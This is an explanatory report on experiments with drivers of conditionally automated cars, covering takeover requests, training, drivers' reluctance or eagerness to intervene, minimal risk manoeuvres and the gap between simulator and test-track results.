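Lu and colleagues recruited 41 people and analysed the driving of 38. The participants played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while a simulated car drove them through a town at 50 km/h. At some zebra crossings, pedestrians stepped out from behind a bus stop or a truck, and the car issued a take-over request 5 seconds before it would hit them. The researchers chose 5 seconds to be demanding but manageable. In an earlier experiment that they cite, almost all drivers crashed when given only 2 seconds.

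In one of the drives, the car also issued a monitoring request 12 seconds before each crossing, whether or not there were pedestrians. Drivers then had their hands on the wheel about 3 seconds earlier, on average, than with only a take-over request, but they braked only 0.44 seconds earlier, after 1.86 seconds instead of 2.30. This difference is another reason to measure the intervention as well as the driver's readiness.

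Lu and colleagues calculate that braking for 0.44 seconds longer at 8 m/s² takes another 13 km/h off the speed. In the motorway example above, this gain would let the driver who braked after 5.5 seconds stop just short of the obstacle instead of hitting it at 48 km/h. The smallest time to collision also rose from 2.56 to 2.83 seconds, and 31 of the 38 participants preferred the car that gave both requests.

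Drivers rarely intervened needlessly after a monitoring request, braking in only one of 114 cases in which no pedestrians appeared. But they may have learned to wait for the take-over request. In a final drive, the car issued a monitoring request but no take-over request, and three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians even though they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

Monitoring requests work best at places that a map can mark in advance, such as crossings and known roadworks, so they would help little with a load that has fallen onto the road. Drivers might also start to ignore the requests if the car issued them too often. The participants received only a few in each drive of about 15 minutes at most.

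Training can help without any change to the car. In a 2026 experiment reported in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues divided 48 new drivers into three groups. The first learned only how to use the system. The second also discussed real crashes and learned about the system's limits, the effects of distraction and a driver's legal responsibilities. The third did all of this and practised takeovers, with feedback after each attempt.

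Every participant then made four takeovers before roadworks or thick fog, with a time budget of 6 or 10 seconds. Until the request, they did arithmetic or a memory task on a screen. Both fuller courses reduced takeover time by about 0.8 seconds compared with the basic one. Practice didn't reduce it further, but drivers who had practised found the takeovers less demanding than the other two groups did. They also stayed about 11 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than the drivers with basic training.

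Some of the improvement may have come from how the drivers behaved before the request. Those who took the fuller courses spent 11 to 13 percentage points more of that time looking at the road ahead, and those who had practised also completed fewer of the arithmetic tasks. The courses stressed the driver's supervisory duties, and Wang and colleagues told participants that their task was to supervise the car as well as operate it. Supervising is a Level 2 driver's job, so if training works mainly by persuading people to watch the road, it takes away some of the freedom to look elsewhere that Level 3 is supposed to offer.

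Lessons about responsibility might also make drivers less reluctant to act. The experiment can't isolate this effect, because the drivers who learned about their responsibilities also learned about the system's limits. Their trust in the car didn't reliably differ from the other groups', so there is no sign that they took over sooner because they trusted it less. Wang and colleagues tested everyone straight after the training, but a Level 3 driver may need these skills a year later.

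Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested adding a smell to the takeover request in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*. Eighteen people sat through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving before the car asked them to take over and avoid a stationary vehicle. The request was always a sound. In some trials an experimenter also released peppermint scent, on a cue that came either with the sound or 3 seconds before it.

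| Reminder | Average takeover time | Collisions | Noticed the scent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 3.78 s | 6 of 12 | No scent released |
| Scent cue with the sound | 3.18 s | 7 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Scent cue 3 s earlier | 2.12 s | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The early scent seems to have worked best, but only two of the eight people who received it said they noticed it, and it is hard to see how it could have prepared the other six. The researchers also lost 21 of their 54 planned trials to technical problems and had takeover times for only 26 of the remaining 33. Each type of reminder was also tested in a different version of the driving scenario. Wang, Luo and their colleagues therefore don't claim that the timing of the scent caused any of the differences.

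Sixteen of the 33 trials ended in a collision, even though the participants had been monitoring the road and had nothing else to do. Their average takeover times, between 2 and 4 seconds, were typical. Those who received the scent cue with the sound took over 0.6 seconds sooner than those who heard only the sound, but crashed about as often.

### What simulators cannot show

Simulated crashes cannot hurt drivers, and it is hard to know which way this biases the results. Drivers can safely wait to see what the car does, as one curious participant in Lu and colleagues' study did. The researchers suspect that the virtual hazards encouraged this kind of waiting in their final drive.

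But a bad swerve in a simulator also harms no one, so a driver who would hold back on a real motorway for fear of hitting a motorcyclist may act freely. If fear of making things worse causes reluctance, a simulator removes much of the cause. In Louw and colleagues' experiment, drivers avoided the car ahead mainly by steering in 68 of 124 events, although earlier research on manual driving had found braking to be more common.

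Take-over requests also come far too often in most experiments. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) asked 57 drivers to make nine takeovers each. The request always came 30 to 60 seconds into a drive, and the researchers had told participants to respond immediately. Drivers in such an experiment are waiting for the request, whereas the driver of a real Level 3 car might go weeks without one and won't have been told that day to expect it.

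Drivers improve quickly with practice, so an average over several takeovers makes them look better prepared than they would be for their first real emergency. All the collisions in Louw and colleagues' experiment happened the first time the car ahead braked hard in the automated drive. Three-quarters of them involved drivers who had not yet done the matching manual drive, in which the car ahead also braked.

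Studies tend to leave cases in which the driver does nothing out of their results. Louw and colleagues excluded one case in which the driver never responded. Schnebelen and colleagues excluded five participants because of technical faults or improper manoeuvres, and they count a failure to respond as improper. Lu and colleagues excluded one event, in which a driver deliberately did not brake, from their analysis of driving performance, but kept that driver's other takeovers. These decisions are reasonable, since a driver who never takes over has no takeover time to measure. But an extremely reluctant driver would also do nothing, so average takeover times leave out the most extreme reluctance.

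## Simulator experiments in which the driver must decide unasked

Drivers normally do nothing while a Level 3 car is driving itself, so inaction is hard to interpret. A driver who does not react to a hazard when the car makes no request may have missed it, trusted the car to handle it, or held back despite thinking they should intervene. In one experiment almost nobody intervened in time, while in others most people took over even though the car needed no help. Much of the difference probably comes from what the drivers were doing beforehand and what the researchers had told them.

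### A car that drifts out of its lane

The poorest responses came from an experiment in a real car on a test track, not a simulator. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes the experiment, which the German vehicle-inspection company ran with Dresden University of Technology. The 49 participants, aged 18 to 56, had never used a highly automated car and believed they were riding in a Level 3 one. In fact, a safety driver in the passenger seat was driving it with a joystick hidden behind a low partition, a setup known as a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle.

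During the 40-minute drive, participants read, answered emails or did something else of their choice, as Level 3 allows. After several uneventful laps, the car prompted them to take over. Some saw a reason on the display, "sensor malfunction", while the others got a false alarm with no apparent cause. A few minutes later, the safety driver staged a silent failure, in which the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane with no warning on the display.

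Nobody took control both safely and in time. Six people took over slightly late, when the car was already partly in the oncoming lane, and barely kept it from leaving its own lane completely. Another 40 acted too late or not at all. DEKRA doesn't account for the remaining three. When the car clearly asked for a takeover, people had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average, although four apparently made no attempt to take over.

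These results don't show how much a request would have helped during the drift, because no driver received one then. The 5.1 seconds covers only the time it took to grasp the wheel, yet it is nearly twice the average takeover time in simulators, which researchers usually measure to a later action. DEKRA's psychologists think people needed the time to understand the traffic. Some must also have had to put down a book or laptop.

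Most of the 40 probably missed the danger. Their heart-rate variability, a sign of stress, hardly changed during the drift, and DEKRA concludes that most people didn't recognise it as dangerous. A slow drift produces little movement that a person can feel. Participants spent about 35% of their time looking at the road and the car's controls when nothing had gone wrong, about 44% after an unnecessary request, and 54% after the drift.

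A few participants may have seen the drift and waited. DEKRA groups people who acted too late with people who never acted, so the number who waited is unknown. Those who had seen the "sensor malfunction" message had some reason to trust the car when it gave no warning, since it had just appeared to detect a fault of its own. But trust in the car didn't differ reliably between them and the people who had received a false alarm.

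### A car that follows too closely

In a simulator experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the probability of a collision was 6% when the car gave a timely warning and up to 52% when it didn't, according to UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*. Distraction is a less likely explanation for these crashes, because the published procedure gave participants nothing to do except watch the road.

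In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026), participants rode behind another vehicle at about 60 km/h in a simulated Level 3 car. Each made four drives of about five minutes in light and heavy traffic, half of them with a warning. At a random moment two to four minutes into the drive, the car's following distance fell from 7 seconds to 3.5. The vehicle ahead later slowed, for example at a junction. In the drives with a warning, the words "Warning: Please Brake" appeared when the time to collision dropped below 5 seconds.

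The conference paper covers only trust. It doesn't include the two collision figures, and Correa-Jullian and colleagues leave crash rates for later work. After discarding faulty sessions, they analysed data from only 50 of the 72 volunteers, whereas UC Davis refers to all 72. "Up to 52%" presumably describes the worst condition, perhaps heavy traffic, so a warning may have made less difference on average.

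The figures also don't measure the consequences of never taking over, because the crashes seem to have involved drivers who had taken over, perhaps too late or too clumsily. The paper describes a drive as ending when the driver either completed the route or hit something after regaining control. If the driver didn't take over, the car tried to keep its 3.5-second distance. UC Davis also reports that heavy traffic made steering more erratic and often outweighed the benefit of a warning.

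The car may not have been following dangerously closely at first. Correa-Jullian and colleagues give the distance as a time to collision, but two cars travelling at the same speed never collide, so they probably mean the time gap between the cars. A gap of 3.5 seconds, about 58 metres at 60 km/h, is longer than the two seconds that many drivers learn to keep. A participant could have watched the gap shrink and reasonably seen no need to act until the vehicle ahead slowed.

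The instructions may also have discouraged participants from intervening. Participants could take control at any time, but the researchers preferred them to stay in automated mode. They had practised responding to a warning during training, so they may have assumed that no warning meant the car was coping.

Before the drives, 98% of the volunteers agreed at least slightly that they would like to take back control if they disliked how the car drove, and 90% trusted their ability to do so. The share who said they would feel safe in an automated car fell from 74% before the drives to 28% afterwards. They rated their trust in the car at 3.89 out of 7 after drives without a warning, compared with 4.96 after a warning in light traffic. They gave these ratings at the end of each drive, so the ratings can't show whether people distrusted the car before they decided to act.

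### Stepping in when the car would have coped

In Japan, people who knew that the car would not ask them to take over often did so while it was driving safely. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, put 23 researchers from the Japan Automobile Research Institute in a simulated Level 3 car. It drove along a two-lane residential street at 40 km/h until it reached a stopped vehicle, which it could pass only by entering the oncoming lane. The car could handle every scenario without help, but the experimenters didn't tell participants this.

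Each participant experienced 12 scenarios, for a total of 276 overtaking manoeuvres. Participants took over in 57 of them, or 21%. The table groups the scenarios by oncoming traffic.

| Oncoming traffic | What the car did | Driver took over |
|---|---|---|
| No vehicle nearby | Overtook without stopping | 8 of 92 |
| Vehicles close together | Stopped and waited | 15 of 92 |
| A vehicle far away | Stopped and waited | 34 of 92 |

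Participants intervened most when the oncoming vehicle was far away, and said they worried that the car might not have detected it. Muslim and colleagues conclude that drivers took over because the car's driving seemed unsafe, not because they wanted to take risks that the car avoided.

Impatience may also explain some of these interventions. The car waited despite a gap of about 266 metres, and some participants said they would take control because it was too slow or cautious. People who took over in these scenarios also completed the manoeuvre significantly faster than the car did. Pulling out because the car is waiting too long is a different decision from braking because it may have failed to detect something.

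After each scenario, participants also said whether they had wanted to take control. In 108 cases they had wanted to but hadn't, and in 57 they had taken control, so participants who wanted control didn't take it about two-thirds of the time. In another 110 cases they had not wanted to intervene, and in one they didn't know.

Those 108 cases are the closest thing to reluctance in these experiments. But people can want to take over without thinking that a driver should. In Stampf and colleagues' survey, people sometimes wanted to override a car they thought was behaving properly. Participants in Japan also answered after the manoeuvre, so its outcome may have affected their memory. Leaving the car alone was safe in every case, whatever held them back.

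Participants expected the car to overtake in 83% of cases, including most of those in which they took over or wanted to, so doubts about whether it would try to overtake don't explain their wish to intervene. Their trust in automated vehicles also rose during the experiment, which shows that people can want to take control even while their trust is growing.

These participants were unlike ordinary Level 3 drivers. All were experts, only one was a woman, and they watched the road throughout, although they were free to do other things. An ordinary driver looking at a phone would have had fewer chances to worry about an oncoming car or to correct a real mistake.

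A survey from Minnesota found a similarly widespread wish for control, although the participants did no driving. Morris, Schwieters and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Driver Takeover Decisions and Trust of AVs at Rural Intersections*, recruited 271 American drivers online and showed each five videos of a Level 3 car. The researchers filmed the videos in a simulator, where a colleague in dark clothes and gloves drove, mostly out of shot.

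The car passed through roadworks, a roundabout, an ordinary junction and two J-turns. At a J-turn, a driver crossing a busy dual carriageway from a side road must join the near side and make a U-turn further along. This layout avoids the most lethal side-on crashes but confuses some people.

In about 60% of cases, participants said they would rather take over. The figure ranged only from 57% to 63% across the types of junction, with or without traffic. People who wanted to take over rated their trust in the car 1.69 points lower on a seven-point scale, and their comfort 1.82 points lower. The type of junction had no significant effect on either rating.

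CCAT's *Trust vs. takeover*, a news article from the research centre that funded the survey, presents attitudes as the reason drivers take control. The survey can't establish this, because participants rated their trust right after choosing whether to take over, and some may have given a low rating to match their choice. Still, the lack of any difference between junctions suggests that people were responding more to the idea of automation than to a particular danger.

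Asking people whether they would like to take over seems likely to exaggerate how often they will, so 60% may be too high a forecast. In the Japanese experiment, people also took control or wanted to in 60% of cases, but they took it in only 21%. The people and the roads were different, so the matching 60% figures may be a coincidence.

### Reminding drivers of their duties

If drivers hold back because they have forgotten that they are responsible, a reminder should make them more ready to act. Souders, Agrawal and Peeta (2022), in *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance*, tested this in a simulator with 134 people. Everyone watched a video about the levels of automation and the limits of the Level 3 car they were about to use. Half saw a version that ended with a reminder to pay attention to hazards and be ready to take over, and the rest saw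 one that ended with a list of benefits that more advanced automation might bring. Neither the participants nor the experimenter who dealt with them knew who had seen which version.

Participants then did arithmetic on a tablet while the car drove along a motorway at 65 mph (105 km/h). Each of the three drives ended with a worrying event:

- In the first, the car changed lanes late and passed close to a slower vehicle.
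- In the second, a bus hid a broken-down vehicle, and the driver had to take over.
- In the third, the car was late to brake for a slower vehicle.

In all three events, a single chime signalled that the car might not be able to cope. The car followed it with a take-over request only in the second event. In the other two, drivers had to decide for themselves whether to take over.

The reminder made no detectable difference to how much people watched the road, how quickly they took over or how close they came to a collision. The reminded group took over 163 times and the other group 158 times. Two people in the reminded group crashed, as did one in the other group.

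Almost everyone seems to have been ready to intervene already. Even if all 134 people took over in the second event, the other 187 takeovers must have happened in the two events that the car could handle alone. That is at least 70% of the possible takeovers in those two events, assuming no more than one per drive. A reminder can do little to increase takeovers when so many people already respond to a chime.

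Souders and colleagues suggest two reasons for this readiness. Both groups had learned what a Level 3 driver must do, and the researchers had told them that their pay would depend partly on safe driving, though everyone received the same $45. Because no group went untrained, the experiment could test the effect of one more reminder, but not whether teaching drivers about their duties helps.

As the drives went on, participants spent less time looking at the road, but their time to collision was longer. Souders and colleagues attribute the safer takeovers to practice. But the three events always came in the same order, and the last was the mildest. In that drive, many participants looked up only after noticing that the car had slowed.

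Mental workload can also affect the decision. In *The Influence of Cognitive Load on Operator Decision-Making When Using Vehicle Automation* (2023), Wagner gave people a memory task before online driving scenarios with an ambiguous hazard or a system failure. Participants chose whether and when to take over, and sudden changes in the difficulty of the memory task affected their choices. A driver who has just stopped demanding work may therefore respond differently to the same hazard than one who has been idle.

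### Overriding a car that is already stopping

A driver who takes over during a minimal risk manoeuvre may create a new danger. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) reports four studies of this problem from the Technical University of Munich, first published between 2020 and 2023. The results aren't specific to Level 3, since Level 4 cars perform the same manoeuvres.

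In the first, a video survey, 49 people watched 14 manoeuvres on a three-lane motorway. They preferred the car to change lanes rather than stop, and to move left rather than right. When the car was in the right-hand lane, only about 12% wanted it to stop there and 37% wanted it to stop on the hard shoulder. But when asked only where the car should stop, people chose the hard shoulder. They seem to have accepted it as the best place to stop while hoping to avoid stopping at all.

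Karakaya then tested whether people would act on this preference. In a moving simulator, 56 participants rode at 80 km/h in the right-hand lane until an obstacle blocked the way. The car announced with a tone and a voice message that it would stop, either in its lane or on the hard shoulder. It made no take-over request, although under United Nations Regulation 157 a request normally comes before such a stop. If the driver did nothing, the car would stop without a collision.

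About 64% of participants intervened in at least one of two such manoeuvres. On average, they first intervened 6.0 seconds after the announcement. Nearly all of them tried to pass the obstacle on the left, and four collided with traffic coming from behind.

Karakaya disconnected the accelerator and brake pedals for some participants to test whether blocking the driver's input would prevent harm. These participants intervened about as often as the others and had more dangerous moments. The steering wheel was still connected, for technical reasons. It resisted them, but some still forced the car into the next lane, where they could not brake or speed up to avoid other vehicles. Karakaya concludes that a car has to disconnect the wheel and both pedals to prevent the driver from taking control. That would require steering without a mechanical link between the driver and the wheels.

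The third study instead tested whether advice could influence drivers' decisions to take over. Thirty-six people used a simulated head-up display, which placed graphics over the view of the road. The basic version marked the obstacle and showed the car's planned path. The other version also advised the driver what to do. About 73% of participants took over in at least one of two scenarios, and the advice made no difference to whether they did.

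The advice did change how people drove after taking over. When the middle lane was occupied, 70% of drivers with the basic display still chose to pass on the left, and either braked to wait for a gap or misjudged one and crashed. Among drivers given the advice, 21% chose to pass on the left, and more stopped on the hard shoulder or passed the obstacle on the right. Collisions were less common with the advice but still happened.

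Interviews after both simulator studies indicated that people intervened mainly because they disagreed with the car's plan. They could see a way round the obstacle, but the car was going to stop behind it or beside the road. Some who let the car stop then took a similar risk. Most of them pulled out to the left from a standstill and drove slowly down the middle lane, instead of passing the obstacle on the hard shoulder.

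The fourth study suggests that overriding the car may not simply be a mistake. Karakaya asked 35 people to drive an ordinary car in a simulator, either behind an automated car or in the lane to its left. The automated car stopped on the hard shoulder, stopped in its lane, or swerved left as an intervening driver would. Karakaya compared each person's driving with their earlier driving in an easy situation and a critical one.

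Participants coped best when the automated car stopped on the hard shoulder, less well when it swerved to the left, and worst when it stopped in its own lane. A driver who overrides a car that is about to stop in a live lane, and swerves instead, may therefore make things easier for the traffic behind if the next lane is free. Swerving into an occupied lane caused most of the crashes in the earlier studies.

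Karakaya therefore recommends that the car alert the driver if the lane to the left is free and allow at least 5 seconds for the takeover. If the lane is occupied, the car shouldn't prompt the driver to take over. It should block the driver's input if it can do so completely, and stop on the hard shoulder where there is one. Karakaya hasn't tested this procedure as a whole.

German drivers are generally not allowed to pass on the right in free-flowing traffic, so people elsewhere might prefer the left less strongly. The participants were also young, with an average age under 30 in every study, and they risked nothing by swerving, as in other simulator experiments.

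People seem much less inclined to intervene when a car makes a brief manoeuvre to avoid a hazard. *Do you trust me?* (2023) cites a simulator study by Becker and colleagues in which drivers intervened, sometimes causing a collision, in 16% to 26% of cases when a Level 3 car braked hard for a vehicle that had cut in. In the paper's own real-car experiment, discussed in the next section, only two of 34 drivers intervened. An evasive manoeuvre is soon over and may let the journey continue, whereas a minimal risk manoeuvre leaves the driver stranded at the roadside or in traffic.

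Drivers may also have no time to intervene. Karakaya describes an experiment by Feierle and colleagues in which a car in a city gave people 0.7 seconds before it began to brake hard. None intervened, but that is weak evidence that they approved.

### When it is reasonable to wait

The most likely explanation for most of the failures in the DEKRA experiment is that the drivers never saw the hazard, so willingness to act would not have helped. Reluctance is harder to establish. Eye-tracking can show whether drivers looked at the hazard, but not whether they thought a driver should act, and the Japanese participants described only a wish to take over.

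The hardest case is a driver who sees the hazard and expects the car to deal with it. This belief can be reasonable at one moment and unreasonable less than a second later. In the broken-down van example, the car is travelling at 100 km/h, and the longer it goes without braking, the more likely it is to have missed the van. The probability that it has done so is

*P* = *f* / [*f* + (1 − *f*) × *s*]

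where *f* is the share of vans that the car fails to detect, and *s* is the share of successful approaches in which it would still not have started braking at this distance.

Suppose the car misses one van in a thousand. The values of *s* below are also illustrative.

| Distance to the van | Working cars not yet braking | Probability that the car has missed the van |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 10% | 1% |
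| 120 m | 1% | 9% |
| 100 m | 0.1% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues' ratings for the junction implied that a driver should act once the chance of real danger passes about 21%. By that standard, waiting stops being reasonable somewhere between 120 and 100 metres, a distance the car covers in 0.7 seconds.

If the driver decides to act at 100 metres and takes another second to start braking, about 72 metres remain. Stopping then requires a deceleration of 5.3 m/s², which is possible on a dry road. If the driver takes two seconds, only about 44 metres remain and stopping requires 8.7 m/s². That is more than the 8 m/s² assumed earlier for the tyres, so the car hits the van even though the driver watched the road, reasoned well and never held back.

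The result depends on how well the driver knows the car. Someone who has often seen it brake at 150 metres should become suspicious sooner than someone who has never seen it approach a stationary vehicle. Evidence accumulation models predict a similar difference without assuming that drivers calculate anything. The UCLA participants had watched the car keep a longer distance during training, so they had some basis for noticing a change, but only a few minutes to learn what was normal.

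Knowing the car can stop by itself may also give drivers a reason to wait. Karakaya cites a 2022 simulator experiment by Ichinose and colleagues in which some participants knew their car could perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. All the drivers took over within the 10 seconds allowed after a request, but three of the 14 who knew about the manoeuvre crashed, compared with one of the 14 who didn't. Ichinose and colleagues think the drivers who knew were less prepared, mentally and physically. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

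## Test-track experiments with real cars

Whether a driver who sees a hazard should leave it to the car depends on how the car will respond. Researchers can stage different responses with a real car on a test track. In Swedish experiments with a Level 2 car that did not respond to an obstacle, more than a quarter of drivers hit it. When a self-driving car asked people to take over well before the same kind of obstacle, nobody hit it. In an American experiment, a Level 3 car avoided the obstacle by itself, and nearly all the drivers let it do so.

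### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments with 106 drivers. The automation was Level 2 and very reliable. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers in two of the experiments, 21 (28%) crashed into the obstacle while looking at it.

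Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, later studied videos of these 76 drivers to see what each driver did and when. The car was a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle with a safety driver in the back seat. It followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. Drivers could first see the obstacle as they came over a crest, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front hid it again about 3 seconds later, then swerved out of the lane when the test car was about 3 seconds and 60 metres from the obstacle. The test car didn't brake or give any warning.

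A driver who braked as soon as the obstacle reappeared could have stopped in time with a deceleration of only about 3.3 m/s². None of the 21 drivers who crashed touched the brake. About half of them steered, but too late, and a third never put a hand on the wheel. The other 55 drivers all steered around the obstacle, and six of them also braked.

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last 2 seconds, so inattention during that time can't explain the crashes.

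### What the drivers expected

In interviews that Gustavsson and colleagues published in 2018, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, and some 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. Pipkorn (2022) reports in a doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, that most drivers who avoided the obstacle said they were unsure whether the car would respond or didn't expect it to. Victor and colleagues call the error of the drivers who crashed an expectation mismatch, because these drivers saw the obstacle but wrongly predicted how the car would respond.

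The drivers' trust ratings show the same pattern. After the event, they rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it. Pipkorn and colleagues classed 46 drivers as high-trust, 26 as low-trust and four as in between. All 21 crashes happened in the high-trust group.

Both groups first showed surprise at about the same time, 7 to 8 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the typical high-trust driver began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver. At about 20 m/s, a car travels 16 metres in those 0.8 seconds. A driver with 1.9 seconds left could still have stopped by braking at 5.3 m/s². Stopping with 1.1 seconds left would have taken about 9 m/s², more than the 8 m/s² assumed earlier for dry tyres, so the driver could have avoided the obstacle only by steering.

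Drivers typically showed surprise 2 seconds earlier when the obstacle was a car than when it was a bag, but they didn't steer reliably sooner. If slow detection had caused the late steering, they should have steered sooner when the obstacle was a car. The result is easier to explain if drivers were waiting for their own car to respond, as the accumulation models described above would predict.

How drivers behaved earlier in the drive did matter. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed 54 of the drivers and found that those who crashed had tended to look at the road less, fix their gaze narrowly on the road ahead, or respond slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined these habits was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed, but it would need testing on new drivers. Someone who has barely followed the traffic for half an hour may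 look up in time to see the obstacle but not notice that the car should already have reacted.

The interviews and ratings may be unreliable because drivers gave them after the event, and someone who has just hit a parked car has a motive to say they thought the automation would deal with it. Taken at face value, though, the answers suggest that reluctance explains few of the crashes. If 77% of the 21 drivers who crashed didn't realise in time that they had to act, at most about five could have understood the danger and held back. Those five may instead have reacted promptly but steered badly.

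The experiments also show how a survey could lead researchers to mistake trust in the car for reluctance to intervene. Before the drive, participants were told to intervene for objects in the lane, so most would probably have agreed that a driver should. Half an hour later, many of them watched an object approach and waited. This contradicted the general rule, but they probably believed at that moment that the car would avoid the object.

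### Why instructions and reminders did not prevent the crashes

The participants had more preparation than most car buyers get. Sixteen read instructions, and the other 60 attended classroom training. The researchers stressed that the car had limits, gave examples such as potholes and objects in the lane, and told participants they could steer or brake at any time.

During the drive, a test leader in the back watched each driver's eyes on a video screen. If the driver looked away for too long or too often, the test leader triggered a written instruction to look ahead. If the driver ignored it, the test leader added more insistent signals, such as a sound.

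The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, as intended, but did not include information about whether the car would avoid what they saw there. The instructions before the drive did include it, but the drivers then spent 30 minutes in a car that made no mistakes, and this experience probably outweighed the instructions.

The instructions may still have helped. Every driver received some, so nobody knows how many would have crashed without them.

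### Whether keeping hands on the wheel helps

Thirty of the 76 drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. If they let go for more than 5 seconds, a message told them to steer, and after 10 seconds a sound accompanied the message. The other 46 could take their hands off. The table shows how many drivers crashed.

| | Stationary car | Garbage bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands required on the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 30 (30%) |
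| Hands not required | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 | 12 of 46 (26%) |

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no detectable difference to when they began steering. To compare drivers with the same training, Pipkorn and colleagues looked only at the 60 who had attended the class. Drivers who had to hold the wheel typically began steering 1.3 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Most drivers had followed the requirement, as 28 of the 30 it applied to already had their hands on the wheel before the obstacle came into view.

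Keeping a hand on the wheel saves the second or so needed to reach for it. These drivers had time to reach for the wheel, because they were waiting for the car to act. But the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel may be more useful in other kinds of failure. When a car drifts out of its lane or steers the wrong way, drivers holding the wheel might feel it move and correct it by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road then had to hold the wheel, which led to more successful corrections when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers with both hands on the wheel also can't hold a phone. Pipkorn and colleagues suspect that drivers would stay more involved if they had to apply some force to the wheel, but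 they haven't tested this.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that drivers made their first manoeuvre later and with a shorter time to collision under hands-off Level 2 automation than when driving manually. The manual drivers were also steering and controlling their speed, so hand position may explain little of the difference.

### Requests 18 and 9 seconds before the obstacle

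Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It’s about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, staged the same scene with a car that seemed to drive itself, as a Level 3 car does. They analysed data from 48 drivers. Thirty-three could use a phone, a tablet or anything else they had brought until the car asked them to take over. The request came either 18 or 9 seconds before the car would reach a stationary balloon car. The other 15 drove with adaptive cruise control, which is Level 1, and received no request. The obstacle again appeared after 30 minutes.

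| | Cruise control, no request | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Saw the obstacle before the car in front changed lanes | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Said they realised they had to act | 15 | 17 | 15 |
| Average time left when steering began | 2.8 s | 2.5 s | 3.2 s |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The request was a tone with the message "Autopilot ending". On average, drivers looked at the display after 0.8 seconds and put a hand on the wheel after 2.7 seconds. To take control, they had to hold down two buttons on the wheel for 0.6 seconds. They finished this an average of 4.4 seconds after the late request and 5.0 seconds after the early one.

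Nine extra seconds therefore made little difference to how quickly people took control. In many simulator experiments, drivers with more time have taken longer. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that the hazard in those experiments is usually visible when the request comes and that drivers can take over just by steering or braking, so they can wait until the situation looks urgent. On the track, drivers had to press the buttons before they could do anything else. They did not dismiss the early request as a false alarm, which Huang and Pitts had worried would happen.

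Drivers who got the early request had time to look around, and twice as many of them saw the obstacle from the crest as in the late group. They also steered round it more gently. Peak sideways acceleration was about 1.6 times as high in the late group.

The late group shows most clearly why the requests worked. Eleven of its 17 drivers did not notice the obstacle until the car in front swerved, about 3 seconds before they would have hit it. All eleven avoided it. In the Level 2 experiments, drivers who had been watching the road all along crashed into the same kind of obstacle. The late group had less warning of the obstacle, but they knew they were driving because they had switched off the automation themselves and a recorded voice had then told them to drive the car.

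The cruise control group received no takeover request and also avoided the obstacle every time. These drivers had been steering for half an hour, so they had no reason to expect the car to steer round anything. A request can therefore make it clear who has to act, and so can leaving part of the driving to the driver, but Level 2 automation that steers almost perfectly does neither.

*Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, reported similar results with 17 drivers who took over before roadworks marked out with cones. The takeover request came 5 to 6 seconds before the car in front changed lanes and revealed the cones, and no driver hit any. After 14 minutes of automated driving, four drivers failed to switch off the automation at the first attempt, though all of them had managed it after a drive of four and a half minutes. Pipkorn suggests in her thesis that drivers may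 forget the procedure during a longer drive.

None of the 33 drivers in the balloon-car experiment crashed, but that was partly luck. Three drivers in the early group took 10 seconds or more to switch off the automation. Two of them held the buttons too briefly or pressed in the wrong place. The third was using a phone and a notebook and had both feet up on the seat. If the request had given them only 9 seconds, all three would probably have responded too late or crashed. Six of the 33 drivers took control before looking at the road ahead. With a sample this small, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 9%.

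A real car could not always give such early requests. The obstacle was out of sight until 11 seconds before the car would reach it, so a request at 18 seconds would require information from a map or another vehicle. Requests are useful for problems that the car recognises but can't handle, whereas a car that had detected a stationary vehicle 9 seconds ahead could usually stop by itself, since stopping from 20 m/s in that distance takes a deceleration of only 1.1 m/s².

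Takeover requests can't help when the car hasn't detected the obstacle. In DEKRA's lane-drift test, where the car gave no warning, most drivers probably missed the danger. Researchers therefore still need to test, in a real car, what a Level 3 driver does when they can see an obstacle and the car issues no request.

### A car that avoids the obstacle itself

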